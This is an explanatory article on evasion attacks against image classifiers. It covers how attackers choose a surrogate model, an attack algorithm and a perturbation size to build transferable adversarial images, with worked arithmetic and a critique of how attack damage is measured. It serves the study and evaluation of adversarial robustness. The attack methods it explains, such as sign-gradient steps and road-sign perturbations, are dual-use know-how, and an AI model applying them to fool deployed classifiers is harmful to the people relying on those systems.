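# Surrogate model, attack algorithm and perturbation size: the attacker's choices in an evasion attack on a vision model

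## Evasion attacks and the three choices an attacker makes

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model's output is wrong. It leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the data or the parameters during training. Much of the research on evasion concerns image classifiers, and the changes are often too faint for a person to notice. For example, a person still sees a dog in the picture, but the classifier labels it a cat. Some attacks also work in the physical world. Researchers have caused errors in face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, and in a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

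The idea is older than deep learning. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, that an attacker can compute the alteration from the model's gradient, which lists how fast and in which direction the model's output changes as each pixel changes. One of the groups, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), tested the method on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013.

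Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which someone attacking a deployed system seldom has. The attacker can instead compute the altered image on a different model, the surrogate, and count on the error carrying over to the deployed model, the target. Researchers call this transfer. The attacker must choose which surrogate to use, which algorithm to run on it, and how large an alteration to allow, which is called epsilon.

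### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. In an 8-bit file, each number can take 256 values, spaced 1/255 apart after scaling. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into confidences that sum to 1. The model reports the class with the highest confidence. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. The model is right when the margin is positive, and in an evasion attack the attacker tries to push it below zero.

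An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a specific class the attacker chose in advance. For example, if the attacker wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, a prediction of "yield" counts as failure. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls untargeted attacks error-generic and targeted attacks error-specific. Untargeted attacks are easier, which is why *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses only them in its comparison of nine attacks across 181 models.

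The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives a maximum norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 12.2, while turning one black pixel white gives a maximum norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of only 1.7. Epsilon, the limit on the perturbation's size, is therefore meaningful only when the norm is stated. An epsilon of 8/255 under the maximum norm lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The distortion, which is the size of the perturbation the attack actually used, may be smaller than epsilon.

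### What the attacker can see of the target

How an attacker computes the perturbation depends on what the target gives away. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, sort evasion attacks along these lines:

| Access to the target | What the attacker observes | Where the perturbation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (white-box) | Architecture and weights, hence gradients | The target's own gradient |
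| Scores | Confidences for each image submitted | An estimate of the gradient, built from many answers |
| Labels only | The top class for each image submitted | A search for the places where the label flips |
| None before delivery | Nothing until the altered image arrives | A surrogate |

The two middle rows are query-based attacks. Some papers use "black-box" for everything below the first row, and others use it only for query-based attacks. NIST adds "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives a strict definition of the last row, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while computing the image.

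Fenaux and colleagues regard this last row as the most realistic threat because companies guard their weights and per-user query limits hinder query-based attacks, whereas a transfer attack uses the target only once, at delivery. The point about weights is hard to dispute for a closed commercial service, but it fails for a system built on a public model. The point about queries is weaker than it looks. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit would have to be fairly tight to stop them.

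### What the attacker knows and what the attacker decides

*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy written with self-driving cars in mind, separates an attacker's circumstances from the attacker's decisions. Its "threat model" covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge of the model has five grades, from full access to the weights down to no view of any output. Knowledge of the data has two, since the attacker either has a good part of the training set or can only collect similar images. Capabilities concern how the attacker can deliver the input to the model. Some attackers can edit the digital file, others have to place an object in front of a camera, and some can alter only part of the scene.

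"Attack strategy" covers which model the attacker runs the attack on, which data they feed it, and which search procedure they use. The procedure may follow gradients, use second derivatives as well, or sample candidates at random and keep the promising ones.

An attacker's knowledge of the target limits the choice of strategy but doesn't fully determine it. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights must use a surrogate or queries, but one who can see everything may still want a surrogate. *Wild Patterns* gives the example of decision trees and random forests, which have no usable gradient but can be attacked through a differentiable surrogate.

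Surrogate and algorithm both belong to strategy in this scheme. Assion and colleagues classify epsilon under goals, as the constant that specifies how inconspicuous the perturbation must be. That describes its purpose fairly, but there is still good reason to consider it alongside the other two, because an attacker can make up for a poor surrogate by accepting a more visible perturbation. Treating epsilon as given hides this tradeoff.

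Write *S* for the surrogate, *A* for the algorithm, *T* for the target, *x* for the original image and *y* for its correct label. The altered image is *A*(*S*, *x*, *y*), and the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{S,\,A,\,\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,D(T,\ A(S,x,y),\ y)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A(S,x,y)-x\|\le\epsilon$$

Here *D* is the damage. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the target gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. The expectation is over the images the attacker may have to alter and whatever the attacker does not know about *T*. With this simplest *D* and a fixed epsilon, the formulation is close to that of Fenaux and colleagues, where the attacker's utility is one minus the target's accuracy on attacked images.

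The algorithm *A* does not take the target model *T* as an input, and this causes most of the difficulty. *A* instead increases the surrogate's loss, the number that training reduces and that grows as a model gets an image more wrong. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) formulates the ordinary transfer attack this way, using repeated gradient steps to find the perturbation of size at most epsilon that makes the surrogate's loss as large as possible. The attacker then uses that perturbation on the target. Whether it works there is an empirical question, but both models must at least do the same task, a condition that *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) states explicitly. According to the same paper, attackers usually choose one or several networks as *S* more or less arbitrarily.

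The formula does not limit epsilon. A larger epsilon permits every change a smaller one does, so the best attainable damage cannot fall as epsilon grows, and an attacker with no other concern would erase the picture entirely. Fenaux and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the altered image look the same to a person and keep its meaning. A constraint like this, or a penalty for being noticed, has to come from outside the formula.

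The attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Chen and Liu list both versions of the problem. Seeking the smallest perturbation is sensible when the attacker has the target's parameters but risky otherwise, because an image that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may well not cross the target's. Biggio and colleagues were concerned that, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the target, a defender can correct the label of such an image by slightly adjusting the decision threshold. Their attacker therefore aims for an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

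Several things that affect the damage are out of the attacker's hands:

- The target's weights, which the defender fixed in training.
- Its preprocessing. If the system resizes or compresses what it receives, the network sees a different image from the one the attacker computed.
- Its defences. The defender may have trained the model on attacked images (adversarial training), may run a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, or may try to clean the perturbation off before classification.
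- Sometimes the image. In most experiments the attacker may alter any test picture, but a real one may be stuck with a particular face or road sign, and a camera adds its own changes of distance, angle and light.

An attacker who can read the parameters or query the system can adapt to much of this, but a transfer attacker has to choose the surrogate *S*, the algorithm *A* and the perturbation size epsilon before learning whether the attack works.

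### A worked example with four pixels

Suppose a linear target model classifies a picture of four grey pixels. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The weights are (3, −2, 1, 2) and the constant is −1.36. A positive total means the model classifies the picture correctly. The picture is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6), so the total, or clean margin, is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 − 1.36 = 0.24.

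Suppose first that the attacker knows the target's weights. For a linear model the gradient is simply the list of weights. Under the maximum norm every pixel may move by epsilon, so the attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises the one that has a negative weight, always by the full amount. The margin then falls by 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 units per unit of epsilon. No other perturbation within the limit does better; Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show that for a linear model this step along the signs is the exact worst case. To use up a margin of 0.24 it takes an epsilon of 0.24/8 = 0.03, or 7.65/255. (At exactly that value the margin is zero, and anything beyond it flips the label.)

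An attacker who can't see the target's weights might instead use a surrogate with weights (2, −1, −1, 1). Its signs match the target's for every pixel except the third. Following the surrogate's signs, the attacker moves the third pixel the wrong way, which adds one unit to the target's score per unit of epsilon instead of removing one. The score therefore falls by 3 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6 units per unit of epsilon, and the attack needs an epsilon of 0.04, or 10.2/255.

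The attacker can also keep that surrogate and change the algorithm, using the surrogate's gradient itself instead of its signs. Scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the gradient is (1, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so three of the four pixels now move only half as far as epsilon allows. The target loses 3 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 units per unit of epsilon, and the attack needs an epsilon of about 0.053, or 13.6/255.

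| Direction of the step | Margin removed per unit of epsilon | Epsilon needed | Margin left at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the target's weights | 8 | 0.030 (7.65/255) | −0.011 |
| Signs of the surrogate's weights | 6 | 0.040 (10.2/255) | 0.052 |
| Surrogate's scaled gradient | 4.5 | 0.053 (13.6/255) | 0.099 |

At an epsilon of 8/255, only the attack that uses the target's own weights works. At 11/255, the attack that uses the surrogate's signs also works, and at 14/255 all three attacks work. Changing the surrogate, the algorithm or epsilon alone can determine whether the attack succeeds.

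In this example, the ranking of the two algorithms reverses when the perturbation is measured by the Euclidean norm. Per unit of Euclidean length, a step along the signs of the surrogate's gradient removes 3 units of margin, while a step along the gradient itself removes 3.4. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the norm. The example also shows the risk of stopping early. If the surrogate's own margin on this picture is 0.15, the sign step reduces it to zero at an epsilon of 0.03, because the surrogate loses 5 units of margin per unit of epsilon. An attacker who stops there leaves the target with a margin of 0.06.

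A poor surrogate is still better than none. An attacker who picks the four signs at random removes nothing on average, and only two of the sixteen possible patterns remove 6 units or more. Luck can help with four pixels, but there is practically no chance of it with 150,528 values, because random contributions cancel while aligned ones add up. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the effect of the sign step grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than epsilon. They also tested the step on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. At an epsilon of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That epsilon is large, but they consider it fair for images whose pixels are nearly all either ink or blank.

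Deep networks are not linear, so this arithmetic applies to them only roughly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it did not hold. The original and attacked images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network bent more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. An attacker therefore cannot calculate the epsilon needed for a real target by dividing the margin by a sum of weights. The linear explanation supports only a weaker claim, that the surrogate supplies a direction and the target responds to it more or less strongly.

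### Where the three choices run together

Splitting the attacker's problem into surrogate, algorithm and epsilon is a simplification. A query-based attack may use no surrogate, in which case the number of queries replaces *S*. An attacker who can query the target may also combine the two approaches, either by training the surrogate on the target's outputs, as Biggio and colleagues suggested, or by using a surrogate to guide the queries. *SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023) instead classifies attacks by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether the attacker can query interactively, and how much auxiliary data the attacker has. When Suya and Hong added surrogate models to an older query-based attack that had looked weak, the result overturned a published claim that a newer method was superior.

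The attacker often does not choose epsilon. According to *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), all transfer attacks have it as a parameter, but in experiments a benchmark usually sets the value. Fenaux and colleagues took their values from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, which uses 4/255 for ImageNet photographs and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Outside the laboratory, the size of a sticker or the attention of whoever looks at the picture may determine epsilon.

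Some attackers make none of these choices. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything.

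## How the damage of an attack is measured

Which of two attacks on the same target ranks higher can depend on how damage is defined, so calling one "the best attack" requires a definition of *D*, the damage in the attacker's problem. The simplest definition counts every wrong answer. Others count only the errors the attack caused, only those that produce one chosen label, or only those achieved with a small perturbation. None of these measures how much harm an error does. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and concluded that research on transfer attacks lacks standard evaluation criteria.

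### Four measures on one hundred road signs

Suppose a target model labels 100 pictures of road signs, none of which shows a speed limit. It gets 88 right and 12 wrong, and one of the 12 wrong answers is "speed limit". An attacker who most wants that answer tries two attacks.

Attack A turns 20 of the 88 correct answers into errors, one of which is "speed limit". It also accidentally corrects 2 of the old mistakes, but not the "speed limit" one. Attack B causes 19 new errors, 6 of them "speed limit", and leaves the old mistakes as they were.

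| Measure | Calculation | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, on images the target first got right | New errors / 88 | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Error under attack | All errors / 100 | 30% | 31% |
| Added error | Error under attack − 12% | 18 points | 19 points |
| Targeted success | "Speed limit" answers / 100 | 2% | 7% |

Attack A has the higher success rate and attack B is ahead on everything else. On the first three measures they are one picture apart, which would be noise in a real test, but B is far better at producing the label the attacker wants. (Even the targeted figures include the one picture that the target called a speed limit before anyone touched it. Without it they are 1% and 6%.)

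The success rate and the added error differ because added error subtracts the images an attack accidentally corrects from the new errors it causes. Added error can therefore be negative. Fenaux and colleagues list an attack called SSAH at 28.17% "accuracy degradation" against defended ImageNet models, but those models misclassified 28.34% of the images with no attack, so SSAH reduced their error by 0.17 percentage points.

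Targeted success is also called the "matching rate", which *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) defines as the share of attacked images that the target gives the attacker's chosen label. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) allows a looser version, which only requires the chosen label to be among the target's top few guesses. Attacks succeed much less often when they must produce a particular label. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an attack called OPS on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and tested the resulting images on three other undefended networks. At an epsilon of 16/255, the attack caused an error on 71.9% of images on average, but when aimed at a specific label it succeeded on only 11.7%.

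### Errors the target makes anyway

Many papers report error under attack and call it attack success rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues do this in their benchmark, counting every attacked image that the target gets wrong. One of their attacks, I-FGSM, repeats the sign step many times with a small step size. It scores 39.7% against an adversarially trained model and 36.5% against VGG-16, an older network with no defence, which makes the defended model look easier to fool. But adding momentum to the attack raises the VGG-16 figure to 57.9% and the defended model's figure only to 40.6%. Because the defended model's figure barely rises under the stronger attack, it probably consists mostly of mistakes the model also makes on unaltered images.

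Fenaux and colleagues report enough data to separate total error from the error an attack adds. Their highest "accuracy degradation" on defended CIFAR-10 models is 29.47%, for an attack called VNI-FGSM. The same models misclassify 12.28% of the unaltered images, so the attack adds 17.19 points of error. The paper uses "accuracy degradation" for both measures, and confusing them can badly mislead a reader. The best attack from a defended surrogate adds 3.7 times as much error as the best from an undefended one (17.19 points against 4.61), but the total error is only 1.7 times as high (29.47% against 16.89%).

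Total error is still the right measure for some decisions. A defender choosing between two models is affected by all of the chosen model's mistakes, whether or not an attacker caused them. The undefended CIFAR-10 models in the same study misclassify 5.98% of unaltered images, so a defender who installs a defended model and is never attacked loses about 6 points of accuracy, a loss that added error does not include.

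The other remedy is to leave out the images the target already gets wrong. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* calls it "less meaningful" to study transfer between models that both misclassify the original image, since there is no correct prediction to change. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use 500 images that every surrogate and target in the comparison classifies correctly. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses 496 images that all five of its classifiers classify correctly with a confidence of at least 0.98.

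Testing only on pictures that every model gets right has its own drawback, because those pictures are easy. Their margins are likely to be larger than average, so success rates on them probably understate how often the attack would succeed on ordinary inputs. The selection does make comparisons between attacks cleaner, which is its purpose in these papers.

### Dividing by white-box success

Some targets resist nearly every attack. If an image computed on a surrogate fails against such a target, the surrogate may have pointed in the wrong direction, or the target may simply be tough. Wang, Zheng and colleagues try to tell these apart with a normalised transfer success rate:

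$$\text{normalised transfer success}=\frac{\text{success of images computed on the surrogate}}{\text{success of images computed on the target itself}}$$

Both rates are for the same target, attack algorithm and epsilon. A value of 0.5 means the attack succeeds half as often with the surrogate as it does with white-box access to the target.

Their results for four adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255, attacked with PGD (I-FGSM with a random starting point), show why the division is useful. Images computed on a ViT-B network fool ResNet-50 7.4% of the time and ConvNeXt-B only 1.6% of the time, a ratio of nearly five to one. But ConvNeXt-B is also harder to fool with full access, with a white-box success rate of 14.2% against 32.2% for ResNet-50. The normalised rates are 0.23 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ConvNeXt-B. The surrogate therefore suits ResNet-50 better by a factor of about two,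 and the rest of the gap arises because ConvNeXt-B is harder to fool in general.

Dividing an attack's transfer success rate by its direct success rate is misleading as a way to choose between attack algorithms. With the same surrogate and a Swin-B target, PGD succeeds on 5.4% of images and OPS on 3.6%. When the attacks are run directly on Swin-B, PGD succeeds on 32.4% and OPS on 8.4%. OPS therefore has the higher ratio, 0.43 against 0.17, even though PGD succeeds more often in both settings.

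| Attack on Swin-B | Transfer success | White-box success | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.4% | 32.4% | 0.17 |
| OPS | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.43 |

PGD fooled the target on 27 of the 500 images and OPS on 18, so an attacker would pick PGD. The normalised rate makes OPS look two and a half times as good because OPS is a weak white-box attack on this target.

The normalised rate is also sensitive to a few images when its denominator is small. The 8.4% is 42 images. If OPS had fooled ten fewer, its normalised rate would have risen to 0.56 with no change in transfer, and if it had fooled none, the rate would be undefined. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report the rate only where white-box success is above zero and recommend it for comparing targets of different robustness, which avoids the most serious cases.

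*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) uses a similar-sounding measure with a different denominator. Its "untargeted transfer rate" is the share of images fooling the *surrogate* that also fool the target. This measures how well the attack transfers between models, but not how often it fools the surrogate. An attack that fools its surrogate on 4 images out of 500, and the target on 3 of those 4, scores 75%.

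### Putting distortion back in

All of these rates count every success equally, however much the attacker had to change the picture. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that this rewards large perturbations. Their example is an attack that stops once it has fooled the surrogate. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a large perturbation, which will also fool most weaker targets. The resulting high success rate is little evidence that the surrogate gave a good direction for the perturbation.

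The linear target with four pixels fails at an epsilon of 0.03 along the signs of its own weights and at 0.04 along the signs of the imperfect surrogate. Suppose a robust surrogate has the imperfect signs and fails only at 0.06. The attack stops at 0.06, past the 0.04 it needed, and succeeds. Now suppose a fragile surrogate has exactly the target's signs but fails at 0.02. The attack stops there, the target keeps a margin of 0.08, and the attack fails. The robust surrogate therefore has the higher success rate, even though the fragile one has the better direction.

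Fixing epsilon helps, but two attacks with the same limit may still change the image by different amounts. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* notes that an attack may transfer more "just because it changes the image more", so it compares only similar algorithms that change the image by similar amounts. It also cautions that when the perturbation is very small, rounding the image to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can undo a barely successful attack.

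Reporting the average distortion of the successful images next to the success rate doesn't settle the matter either. An attack that succeeds only on easy pictures will have a low average for that reason alone. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports both numbers but adds a curve, the operating characteristic, which gives the probability of success for every upper limit on distortion. Maho and colleagues make this curve the basis of their method. They define it as

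$$P(D)=\Pr\big[\operatorname{dist}(x_a,x)<D\big],\qquad \operatorname{dist}(x_a,x)=\frac{\|x_a-x\|_2}{\sqrt N}$$

where $x_a$ is the altered image that fools the target and *N* is the number of colour values. Here *D* is a limit on distortion rather than the damage. Dividing by the square root of *N* turns the Euclidean norm into a typical change per colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale. A good attack has a curve that climbs early. Against one small network, CoaT-Lite, a white-box attack fooled half the images at a distortion of 0.19, while a query-based attack needed 9.7 to do the same.

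These two attacks serve as the ends of a scale. The transferability score measures where the transfer attack's curve lies between them:

$$T=\frac{\int_0^\infty \big(P_{\text{transfer}}(u)-P_{\text{query}}(u)\big)\,du}{\int_0^\infty \big(P_{\text{white-box}}(u)-P_{\text{query}}(u)\big)\,du}$$

The integrals are simpler than they look. When an attack eventually succeeds on every image, the area above its curve equals the average distortion it needs, so

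$$T=\frac{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{white-box}}}$$

If the white-box attack needs an average distortion of 1 and the query-based attack needs 9, a transfer attack that needs 5 scores 0.5. A transfer attack scores 1 if it matches the white-box attack and 0 if it only matches the query-based one. If it needs 13, it scores −0.5, and the attacker would have done better to use the query-based attack. The average score was negative when Maho and colleagues picked surrogates at random.

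Because the score compares averages, a few images that need large distortions can dominate it. Suppose the transfer attack needs a distortion of 3 on nine images and 90 on the tenth. Its average is 11.7 and its score is −0.34, although on the first nine images it needs only a third of the query-based attack's average. The full curve would show that one image caused the negative score, but the score alone does not. Distortions that large do occur. In one of the paper's illustrations, the worst surrogate needs a distortion of 128.7 to fool the target, while the best needs 6.94. No attacker would send the image with a distortion of 128.7, but it still counts in the integral.

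The score also assumes that the attacker takes only a direction from the surrogate, and that an oracle then supplies the exact distortion along that direction at which the target's answer changes. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that no such oracle exists, but say that a few queries to the target give a good estimate. That is reasonable for an attacker who can send queries. An attacker who has only one attempt must guess the distortion and will sometimes guess too low or too high, so for that attacker the score is an upper bound on how well the direction can work.

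The ends of the scale also depend on the attacks that define them. For each image, Maho and colleagues take the best of four white-box attacks and the best of three query-based attacks with 2,000 queries each. A better query-based attack would lower every positive score even if the transfer attacks stayed the same.

*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) gives each successful image a reward that shrinks as distortion grows, gives each failure zero, and averages over all images. A heavily distorted success therefore lowers the average no more than a failure would. But the evaluator has to choose how fast the reward shrinks, and two sensible choices may rank the same attacks differently unless the reward measures something real.

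### From errors to harm

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, base their estimate of risk on the chance that nobody notices the attack. They consider an operator who runs a system such as an upload filter for copyrighted pictures, and they define the risk as the probability of damage times its cost. Damage occurs when an attack changes the model's answer and the detector, who may be a person looking at the picture, misses it.

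To estimate the probability, the operator plays the attacker. On each test image the operator runs every attack the attacker might have and keeps the smallest perturbation that works, of size $d_i$. The estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{damage}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\,:\,\text{success}}\Psi(d_i)$$

where *n* is the number of images and Ψ(*d*) is the probability that a perturbation of size *d* goes unnoticed. Suppose three images out of four give way at 2/255, 5/255 and 12/255, and perturbations of those sizes go unnoticed with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The fourth never gives way. The estimate is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.4. A success rate at 8/255 would count the first two images in full and ignore the third.

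Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that detection depends on the size of the perturbation and not on the model, so the operator has to measure Ψ with real inspectors only once for each application. This assumption saves a lot of work, but it is the weakest part of the method, since two perturbations of equal size can look quite different to a person.

Their experiment shows why they wanted to avoid a fixed limit. They ran 24 attack settings on four CIFAR-10 models, using 200 images. At a limit of 2/255, attacks succeeded on 16% of images against one adversarially trained model (Engstrom) and 20% against another (Rice). At 8/255 the order was reversed, with 48% for Engstrom and 42% for Rice. The estimated probabilities of damage were 0.44 for Engstrom and 0.43 for Rice, which is practically a tie on 200 images and a less misleading comparison than the success rates at either limit alone.

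They had no human detector in this experiment. In place of Ψ they used the average resistance of the four models, treating a perturbation as likely to go unnoticed if most of the models withstood it. The results are therefore relative to the models tested, and adding a fifth would change the other four numbers. The simulated attacker is also stronger than a transfer attacker, who can't check which perturbations fool the target and keep the smallest. For transfer attacks, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose attacking the target with perturbations made on at least one surrogate that resembles it and one that doesn't, then estimating the risk by regression. They report no experiments, and their "risk" is again the likelihood of success, with no term for the damage a successful attack does.

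Klemenc and Trittenbach include a cost term but assume it is constant. A constant scales the risk of every model and every attack equally, so it can't change any ranking. The assumption fails when a rare error does more damage than many common ones.

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 pictures of road signs, one attack makes the target model confuse two parking signs 200 times, with a harm of 1 per error. Another makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit 5 times, with a harm of 100 per error. If the perturbations go unnoticed with probability 0.9 in both cases, the probability of damage per picture is 0.18 for the parking attack and 0.0045 for the stop-sign attack. The parking attack therefore looks 40 times as bad if every error is treated as equally harmful. With the actual harm values, the expected harm per picture is 0.18 for the parking attack and 0.45 for the stop-sign attack, so the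 stop-sign attack is worse.

A measure of damage should depend on which error the attack causes. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a cost matrix with one entry for each pair of true class and wrong answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coarser measure, which multiplies each attack's probability of success by a single severity. One severity per attack is enough if it equals the average damage of the errors that do harm, but that average is easy to get wrong.

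Suppose a single attack causes all 205 errors, and the stop-sign perturbations are so large that they go unnoticed with probability only 0.2. The probability of damage is 0.181 and the average cost of an error is 3.4, which multiply to 0.62. The true expected harm is 0.28, because inspectors catch most of the expensive errors. The safe procedure is to multiply cost by the chance of going unnoticed for each image, and only then take the average:

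$$\text{expected harm}=\frac1n\sum_{i\,:\,\text{success}} C(y_i,\hat y_i)\,\Psi(d_i)$$

where $C(y_i,\hat y_i)$ is the cost of answering $\hat y_i$ when the truth is $y_i$. With a constant *C* this reduces to the original estimate.

Filling in the matrix is harder than writing the formula. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 possible errors, and *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) says that costs may be hard to quantify and uses values that seem plausible. Papers also differ on whose costs to count. The 2018 paper counts harm to whoever deploys the model, while *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) sets an entry to zero where an attacker has no significant incentive to cause the error. The harm to the deployer can differ from the gain to the attacker. For example, someone who gets a copyrighted film past an upload filter may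 gain very little while the platform faces a lawsuit, and a matrix of the platform's losses would then predict the attacker's choices badly.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the stop-sign error occurs on 5 pictures in 1,000, a random test of 200 pictures, the number Klemenc and Trittenbach used, will contain no such error 37% of the time. The estimate would be right on average over many tests, but an operator who runs only one has a good chance of concluding that the most harmful error never happens. Testing stop signs separately works better. If 50 of the 1,000 pictures show stop signs, the attack succeeds on a tenth of them, so a test on 200 stop signs should turn up about 20 errors. The operator can then weight the result by how often stop signs appear in use.

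## Which surrogate models produce attacks that transfer

A surrogate is useful to the extent that perturbations that raise its loss also raise the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for this that separates the surrogate's contribution from the target's. The formula is only approximate for deep networks, but it helps interpret the experiments, two of which appear to contradict each other.

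### The gradient-alignment account

Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image and $g_S$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. For a small enough perturbation δ, the target's loss changes almost linearly:

$$\ell_T(x+\delta)\approx \ell_T(x)+\delta^\top g_T$$

The attacker cannot see $g_T$ and so maximises $\delta^\top g_S$ instead. Under the Euclidean norm, the best perturbation of length ε points along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta=\epsilon\,g_S/\|g_S\|_2$. Putting this into the first equation gives the rise in the target's loss:

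$$\Delta\ell_T=\epsilon\,\frac{g_S^\top g_T}{\|g_S\|_2}=\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\cos\theta\ \le\ \epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is the share of the white-box attack's effect that the transfer attack keeps. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way. This is always true when the surrogate is the target itself, so the upper limit on the right is the effect of the white-box attack. If the cosine is negative, the attack lowers the target's loss, which helps the defender.

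The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so two surrogates whose gradients have the same direction produce the same perturbation, even if one reacts ten times as strongly to small changes in the input. Models that resist attack tend to have small gradients, but by this account, small gradients do not rule them out as surrogates.

In the four-pixel example, the target's weights are (3, −2, 1, 2) and the surrogate's are (2, −1, −1, 1). The cosine between them is 9/(√18 × √7), or about 0.80. A Euclidean step of length 1 reduces the target's margin by 4.24 if it follows the target's own gradient and by 3.40, or 80% as much, if it follows the surrogate's. Under the maximum norm, a step of size ε that uses the signs of $g_S$ reduces the margin by 6ε. The largest possible reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute values in $g_T$, or 8ε, so the surrogate achieves a share of 0.75. If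 the two models swap roles, the Euclidean share stays at 0.80 but the maximum-norm share falls to 3/5. Transfer under the maximum norm can therefore be stronger in one direction than in the other, even between two linear models.

With real images, a surrogate may be useful even with a much lower cosine. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 is nearly 40 times higher, but by the formula the attacker still needs a perturbation ten times as large as the white-box attack's to raise the target's loss by the same amount.

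### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The size of the target's gradient, $\|g_T\|$, limits how much damage an attack built on any surrogate can do, and the attacker cannot control it. Demontis and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 8s from 9s and gradually increased its weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The average gradient shrank, and so did the error under attack. They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of model. In their tests, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

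Alignment, measured by cos θ, does depend on the surrogate. In the same experiments, it correlated with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error, as the formula predicts. Measuring it takes little compute, since it requires only one gradient from each model and no attack. But a transfer attacker doesn't have the target's gradient, so can't use alignment to pick a surrogate. Researchers who have access to both models can use it to explain their results.

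Demontis and colleagues add the variability of the surrogate's loss, which does not appear in the formula. They define it as the variance of the loss at one point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_S^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_S]\big)^2$$

Suppose three retrained copies of one surrogate have losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 on the same image, and three copies of another have 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Both surrogates have an average loss of 2, but the variance is 0.007 for the first and 1.5 for the second. An attack that increases the loss of one copy of the second surrogate in many small steps may well end on a peak that exists only in that copy. The target was trained on other data and probably lacks that peak.

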